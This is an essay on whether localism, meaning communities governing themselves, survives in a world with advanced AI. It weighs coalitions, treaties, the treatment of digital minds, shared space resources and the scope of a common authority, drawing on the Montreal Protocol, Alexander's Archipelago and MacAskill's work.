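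Bob could tell everyone that he never gives in to threats, which would give Alice less reason to threaten him. But he would have to keep his word even if she hurt the animals, and a kind person may find that harder than a cruel one. Forethought worries that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so may lose most of their resources to those who do.

Very advanced AI could make contracts almost impossible to break, so strangers could trade without trusting each other. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* notes that groups could use the same kind of binding commitment to make threats believable. A common authority that enforced every contract would therefore also enforce threats, unless it could tell them apart from other contracts.

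A rule against threats would need a way to decide what Alice would have done if Bob did not exist. Asking Bob to pay for larger hen cages is fair if Alice uses small ones because they make eggs cheaper, but it is extortion if she bought them to upset him. The sealed community could say that it had always enjoyed tormenting digital minds, and outsiders might be unable to prove otherwise. Forethought is unsure whether all communities would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

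Even without threats, a bargain reflects what each side can expect if the talks fail. A community that would do well alone can demand more, and one with nothing to offer gets nothing unless somebody else cares about it. So a bargain can end a dispute without being fair to everyone it affects.

### Coalitions that use market access

Countries that agree can sometimes start on their own and make it expensive for others to stay out. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Members had to stop buying those chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that exported refrigerators therefore had a reason to join even if its government did not care about the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations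 eventually joined the treaty.

Whether a coalition grows or shrinks can depend on its starting size. Suppose that joining costs a country $20 billion a year, that it can trade with members only if it joins, and that trade with each member is worth $0.5 billion a year. Joining pays once there are more than 40 members. Each new member then increases the trade that outsiders lose, so the coalition keeps growing. A coalition of 30 would shrink, because its members would save more by leaving than they lost in trade. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it.

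It also helped the treaty that companies were developing substitutes and that poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. The Paris Call on AI, by contrast, does not penalize those who stay out.

The same method could protect digital workers. If most of the world's large markets refused to buy labour from overworked digital minds, a community that gave its workers no rest would lose customers instead of gaining them. Members of the agreement would need to know how foreign firms treated their workers, which is harder to check than whether a refrigerator contains a banned chemical.

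A coalition suits problems in which every contribution helps. If countries with 90 per cent of the world's emissions stop emitting, they prevent 90 per cent of the harm, whatever the others do. The ozone layer can also recover despite some cheating. After 2012, emissions of one banned chemical rose unexpectedly, and scientists used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions later fell. The cheating slowed the ozone layer's recovery but left most of the treaty's gains intact.

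A partial coalition helps less with weakest-link problems because the countries that stay out may matter most. In the earlier example with ten careless communities, a coalition of the other 190 would include 95 per cent of all communities, but eliminating its members' own risk would barely lower the yearly chance of disaster.

Careless countries may also be the hardest to recruit. Losing access to markets hurts a country that trades a lot, but a government willing to let its people live with shortages can endure it. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept building more through years of international sanctions. The threat of lost trade also has to persuade countries to join before a disaster happens. The ozone treaty took more than twenty years to bring in every country, but a laboratory that could release a deadly virus needs to be safe from the first day.

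Trade pressure cannot work on a community that sells nothing, such as the sealed one that torments digital minds for its own amusement. The other communities would have to persuade or pay it to stop, or use force.

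## Whether the global agenda defeats localism

Communities strong enough to make the sealed community stop tormenting digital minds would also be strong enough to make one another do other things. Someone who accepts that they need such strength for digital minds, and then for weapons, orbits, covert persuasion and AI development, may wonder what localism still has to offer. The worry is clearer as an argument with four premises:

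1. Communities cannot settle the questions on the global agenda separately.
2. Those questions carry most of what is at stake.
3. Settling them requires agreement on contested values.
4. An authority strong enough to settle them and enforce the result leaves communities little of substance to decide.

Therefore, the critic concludes, localism is no answer to the question of who settles the values of a world with advanced AI.

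The case against localism depends heavily on whether the global agenda contains most of what matters and whether a common authority would leave communities little to decide. If the agenda contained only a tenth of what matters, localists could hand it to a common authority and keep nine-tenths of their plan. If communities kept a great deal under that authority, localists could concede that the agenda matters most and still value what was left.

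### The shared part and the local part

The agenda is a list of topics, and each topic contains many decisions. Localists can therefore answer premise 1 by splitting the topics.

| Question | What communities must settle together | What each can settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | The worst treatment; how copies count in shared votes | Stricter protection, or having no such minds at home |
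| Dangerous capabilities | How much risk a community may impose on others | How to stay under the limit |
| Space and shared resources | Who may claim what | What to do with a share |
| Persuasion across borders | Disclosure of who is speaking; members' access to facts about leaving | Which foreign messages to let in |
| AI development | Testing and pace of the strongest models | Data centres, and AI in schools and town halls |

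Unifixion compares such exceptions to the limits on free speech in America. Most Americans accept that nobody may publish detailed instructions for a nuclear weapon, but still insist on free speech elsewhere.

The shared part can leave communities little to decide locally. If the common limit on risk is so strict that only laboratories under constant camera surveillance can meet it, a community's freedom to choose its own method means little in practice.

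Somebody also has to decide where the shared part ends, and the European Union's experience is discouraging. Rost describes a procedure that gives national parliaments eight weeks to object that a draft EU law breaches subsidiarity. If the objectors hold at least a third of the votes, the European Commission gets a "yellow card" and must review the draft, though it may keep it unchanged. Parliaments first reached the threshold in 2012, when twelve of them challenged a proposed law on the right to take collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the draft, citing a lack of support from governments, but never accepted that it breached subsidiarity. Fabbrini and Granat, whom Rost cites, found that the parliaments had mostly objected to the law on its merits. If parliaments have trouble separating whether a rule is good from who should make it, communities arguing about digital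 minds probably will too.

### Three ways to measure the agenda

Whether the global agenda carries most of what is at stake depends on how one measures it.

| Measure | Size of the global agenda | Is premise 2 true? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | A small fraction of the rules people live under | No |
| Effect on daily life | Slight for most people while the common rules work; heavy if the rules fail or require constant surveillance | Sometimes |
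| Share of future resources | Nearly everything beyond the Earth | Yes |

Counting rules favours localists. Suppose a community makes one rule on each of a thousand contested matters, from the length of the school day to who may marry, and each of the five shared questions adds ten binding rules. The shared rules are then 50 out of 1,050, or less than 5 per cent. But counting gives a rule about who owns the galaxies the same weight as one about whether cafés may open on Sundays.

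Daily life is a better measure, and it also tends to favour localists. Most people notice the rules of their school, church and employer far more often than they notice a treaty. The ozone agreement changed the chemicals in refrigerators, and hardly any owners could tell. Surveillance is an exception, since everyone would wear Bostrom's freedom tag around their neck all day. Digital workers are another, since a common rule on hours of rest might shape their days more than anything their own community decided. If they came to outnumber people, this exception would cover most daily lives.

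People also tend to overlook what a common rule prevents. In the earlier example, 200 communities each had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing a worldwide disaster, which would come after five or six years on average. If a common rule cut each community's risk to a tenth, the average wait would be about fifty years. Those extra decades would affect daily life more than any local rule about marriage or schooling, though the people living through them would not notice the rule's effect.

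The strongest case for premise 2 comes from future resources. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill in *Better Futures*, argues that the first wave of settlement in space will capture essentially all the resources people will ever be able to reach. A galaxy of flourishing people could be worth billions of times as much as a civilisation confined to the solar system. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, who choose among many groups and cultures, bargain instead of fighting, and live on a restored Earth if they wish. This is roughly the archipelago with everything going right. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could still lose most of the possible value through a mistake its inhabitants might never notice, such as staying too few or being wrong about what makes a life good.

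To show how one mistake could do so much damage, they model the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. In one example the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

If the five shared questions are factors of this kind, a very bad answer to one of them would ruin the future no matter how well communities governed themselves. Local mistakes do less harm because they average out. If ten communities in a hundred choose a terrible system of education, the other ninety still have decent schools.

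This supports premise 2, but it also gives localists a reason to keep the agenda short. Suppose any decision-maker has a 10 per cent chance of getting a certain question disastrously wrong. If a hundred communities decide separately, about ten will go wrong, and the rest can learn from them. If a common authority decides, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone goes wrong together, with no better example to copy. Each question moved from communities to the centre adds another risk of this kind.

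Localists can also reject future resources as the measure of what is at stake. Moorhouse and MacAskill define quantities of value through gambles, so if the common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best feasible future, a coin toss between that best future and human extinction is better than the utopia for certain. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, and that someone could think the gamble better but still wrong to take. Many people would not call it better. A monk who cares about his monastery and the valley around it loses nothing he values if distant galaxies stay empty. Telling him that most of what is at stake lies in those galaxies takes a side in a disagreement that localism was supposed to leave open.

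Although he doesn't care who gets the galaxies, people who do care will divide them, with or without a rule, and the winners may become powerful enough to affect the monastery.

### Where communities must agree on values

Premise 3 is that settling the agenda requires agreement on contested values. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) gives grounds for doubting this. The paper compares society to a patchwork quilt whose patches are communities with their own norms. People have never shared enough values to hold the quilt together, so the stitches are practical ways of living with disagreement and resolving conflicts. The quilt is in danger when those break down.

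Much of the global agenda requires only practical coordination. Communities can keep satellites from colliding, label AI-written messages the same way and report accidents in the same format without anyone changing their view of the good life. A rule against releasing deadly viruses requires a little more agreement, but nearly everyone already shares its aim.

This becomes harder in the paper's example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. A court can end the dispute without converting either side, but it still has to decide whether the baker's conscience or the couple's equal treatment should prevail. The losing side obeys because it accepts the court's authority. So communities may need to agree only on a procedure, which is easier than agreeing on values.

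Agreement on a procedure is hardest to reach when the dispute is about who may take part. Communities cannot vote on how to treat digital minds until they decide whether digital minds vote, or divide the galaxies until they decide whether people who don't yet exist have a claim. A vote cannot settle these questions fairly if its result depends on who is allowed to vote. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for digital minds and shares of space. For persuasion, it applies to the definition of manipulation but hardly at all to disclosure. For weapons and AI development, it applies mainly to how much risk and surveillance people should accept.

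Waiting for people's values to converge may not help. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, argues that reasonable communities disagree about what is good and that these disagreements "don't reliably converge". It favours spreading oversight across many legitimate centres and letting communities adapt AI systems to themselves. If the paper is right, premise 3 is a problem for the critic too. Where agreement is necessary but never comes, either a common authority will impose an answer on communities that reject it, or whoever moves fastest will decide.

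### An authority that nobody can leave

Against premise 4, localists can fall back on Unifixion's advice to keep each global agency's mandate narrow. Unifixion adds that people who want a new global agency should be ready to abolish an existing central one, such as the US Social Security Administration, and infers that their problem can't be very urgent if they refuse. This inference is weak because someone may reasonably want both agencies.

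Unifixion's main historical example also counts against its advice. The Tenth Amendment to the US Constitution limits the federal government to the powers that the Constitution gives it. On Unifixion's account, Franklin Roosevelt used the Great Depression as a pretext to trample that limit, and the government went on to run programmes in health, education and welfare. Many Americans would reply that voters wanted those programmes and kept re-electing people who supported them. On either view, the federal government's mandate grew even though the Constitution had set narrow limits in writing.

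Rost describes three ways a central body can gain powers. Lower governments see it doing its job well and hand it more work, each time by a proper vote. In a crisis it acts beyond its powers, succeeds, and gets approval afterwards. And since problems overlap, it can nearly always show that some neighbouring matter affects its own. His remedies are, in turn, a constitution that makes it hard to hand over powers, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent judge of boundaries. He is discussing a superintelligent authority, which would be under extreme pressure to expand, but he thinks good design might limit even its scope. However, a constitution that makes it hard to add powers also makes it hard to widen a mandate that turns out to be too narrow, which could be fatal in the case of engineered viruses.

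Even if its mandate never grew, the common authority would need the power to overrule every community in order to protect people's right to leave any of them. It could not let a community leave its reach, because the worst ones would leave first. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this a "non-exitable enforcement layer". It describes the problem as probably not fatal, since liberals have long relied on the state to do the same job.

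People can leave a state, though. The legal scholar Ilya Somin favours a strong presumption of open borders and considers nationalism a great evil, yet in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* he opposes a global state because its authority would be almost impossible to escape. He calls it "a regime with no exit" in a summary of his book *Free to Move* for the magazine Reason. Refusing such an authority altogether would keep people free to move between countries, but it would leave the weakest-link problems unsolved.

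For localists, exit is both evidence and a safeguard. When people leave a badly run community, others learn that something is wrong and its leaders lose taxpayers. Neither works on a common authority, because people could not leave it even if they all hated it. Votes, courts and expiry dates would have to constrain it instead, and Alexander says little about any of them. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* objects that he never explains who would staff UniGov, control its military or write the lessons it gives to children. The islanders pay taxes to UniGov but have no say in it, and the post concludes that "the islands are largely irrelevant" because the government decides everything.

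That conclusion goes too far. The ozone treaty also binds every country, but it leaves communities free to decide almost everything else, so being unable to leave an authority doesn't show how much it controls.

It does make any decisions left to communities less secure. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose work Rost uses, defines freedom as no one having unchecked power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. On this view, a community may decide many things for itself and still not be free if an all-powerful authority leaves it alone out of kindness. Premise 4 is more plausible as a claim about security, because even if the authority leaves communities plenty to decide, they will have no way to make it keep doing so.

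Digital minds would extend the authority's role from helping people leave to approving the design of minds. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that designers could make minds that never want to leave, so the enforcement layer would have to restrict what kinds of minds anyone may create, and someone would have to decide which designs are acceptable.

A permanent guarantee of the right to leave is hard to reconcile with the hope of keeping the future open, because the guarantee itself could never be changed. The same survey suggests treating it like a constitution, which people can amend if enough of them agree, but acknowledges that if amendment is hard enough, the guarantee is no different from a permanent one.

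Communities could reduce the danger by dividing the authority. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (2026), a paper on mining the Moon, contrasts monocentric and polycentric orders. In a monocentric order, governments are the only actors that count, and each has its own territory. In a polycentric order, public and private bodies of many sizes have overlapping responsibilities. An orbit registry, a laboratory inspectorate and an office for digital minds could each have its own staff, money and judges.

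Suppose that any such body has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling into the wrong hands. If a single authority handled all five questions, there would be a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of all of them at once. With five independent bodies, the chance of losing at least one rises to about 5 per cent, but losing all five in the same year is nearly impossible. The risks may not be independent, however, because a country that could capture one body could probably capture the others. Five small bodies might also be unable to restrain a community stronger than any of them.

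### What UniGov never had to do

Alexander's essay is a useful check on premise 4, because he tried to keep UniGov, the common authority he proposes, small while still giving it everything it needed. Most of the global agenda has a counterpart among UniGov's tasks.

| Question today | UniGov's nearest task | What is harder now |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Banning war, with a common military | A laboratory can kill people everywhere without anyone invading |
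| Shared resources and harms | Stopping carbon emissions | Space needs rules about ownership as well as limits on damage |
| Persuasion across borders | Keeping out unwanted media | Members may welcome the AI that manipulates them |
| Digital minds | Giving every child a teacher and a way out | Designers can remove the wish to leave |
| Rules of AI development | None | Everything |

A localist can take some comfort from this. Anyone who accepts UniGov already accepts a common authority over war, pollution, broadcasting and the upbringing of children, so four of the five questions require a stronger version of those tasks but no new principle.

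The rules of AI development are new because, when the story begins, overwhelming power already exists and belongs to someone kind who gives most of it away. The wizard who reveals the islands is powerful enough to smite anyone who starts a war, but he doesn't want to rule, and he sets up UniGov because he thinks that would be more natural. In the real world, companies and governments are competing to build something with that sort of power, and an archipelago can come afterwards only if the winner wants one. The rules of AI development will affect who wins and what the winner can do with that power.

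The story's free land has no real counterpart either. According to Slate Star Codex Abridged, UniGov tells every child that it will provide a ship to anyone who gathers enough supporters to settle an uninhabited island. Its capital also admits everyone, including people no other community wants. These promises make the right to leave valuable even to very unpopular people. The real world has no such capital, and its last empty territory is in space, where ownership is one of the questions in dispute.

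Critics and admirers disagree about what these gaps imply. One critic, in a post that calls Archipelago the blog's worst, argues that we can't draw conclusions about our world from a place that needs a magician. A commenter replied that no model applies in full, and that a good one captures what matters for a decision. The comparison supports the commenter on war, pollution and media, where UniGov's tasks are close to real ones. It supports the critic on AI development and land, where the magician does what institutions would have to do.

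### Three verdicts

Unifixion holds that localism survives with a small common authority, and Nozick's framework is the classic version of this position. Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes his remark that the framework is "libertarian and laissez-faire", although perhaps no community inside it will choose to be so. However, according to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas denies Nozick's claim that the framework is equivalent to a minimal state. If Kukathas is right, localists need a separate argument that whoever enforces the framework will stay small.

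*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* argues for pluralism by comparing two possible mistakes. Going slowly because we don't know which values are right wastes some time, whereas spreading the wrong values across the universe is a mistake nobody could correct. The author admits that a commitment to pluralism could itself become permanent, but considers it the commitment that leaves the most options open. The argument depends on power staying spread out, which the author hopes technology favouring defence can achieve. The author warns that distributed power may collapse if that technology is not ready in time. If attack always has the advantage, centralisation may be unavoidable, and the best remaining hope would be that the right people end up in charge.

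Others would settle the shared questions first and leave the rest to local communities. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues borrow from federalism in their plan for governing AI, which relies on checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems. A federation gives some matters to a common government and leaves the rest to its members, which in practice could look much like localism with a small common authority. The two approaches differ when a new question arises. Suppose a community starts editing embryos so that its children need only four hours of sleep, and its neighbours fear that their own children will be unable to compete. Someone who starts from localism would leave the practice alone until the neighbours had shown real harm, while someone who starts from the shared agenda might have a common body decide first whether the question was local. If most future questions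 are hard to classify, the choice of starting point will matter a great deal.

A third group thinks localism is the wrong starting point. Ramsahoye imagines a world where every community is good and everyone lives in the one they prefer. He would still count it as a lesser moral catastrophe if that variety lasted forever, with no process that selected the better communities and so produced moral progress. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that many localists should be uneasy too, because on most moral views the world already contains a catastrophe. Many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith, opponents of abortion count more than 70 million deaths a year, and socialists see exploitation nearly everywhere. Under localism, each of them would have to let what they see as a catastrophe continue in other communities.

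MacAskill's alternative is "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Many moral views would probably flourish in it, so it could contain something like an archipelago of separate communities. But the communities would then be valuable partly because they help people learn what is good, and people might reasonably merge or abandon them once they had learned enough. Localists can reply that somebody would have to judge which communities were better, and that they proposed separate communities because people don't accept one another as judges.

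Much of the disagreement between these verdicts comes from differing beliefs about technology, risk and the nature of ethics. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that people's preferred futures depend heavily on whether they expect attack or defence to have the advantage, whether they fear catastrophic misuse more than concentrated power, and whether they think moral truth exists and is discoverable. Someone who expects cheap vaccines and secure computers will think a small authority is enough. Someone who thinks careful reasoners would eventually agree about ethics has less reason to protect communities they consider mistaken. Two people with the same values could still reach different verdicts because one is more worried about engineered viruses.

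Rost, drawing on the political philosopher Andreas Føllesdal, holds that communities may legitimately choose to govern themselves even when a higher authority would produce better results, because taking part in decisions has value of its own. A town might keep running its own mediocre school after an AI system in the capital had offered an excellent one, and it would not need to believe that its own school was better. This gives the local remainder a value that does not depend on its share of the world's resources, even if premise 2 were true on every measure.

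The value of self-government does not support local control over decisions that affect others. A town that decides alone how much pandemic risk to run is also governing its neighbours, and if it decides alone how its digital workers live, it may be governing beings who have no say. People who value self-government therefore have reason to want those neighbours, and perhaps those workers, to have a vote.
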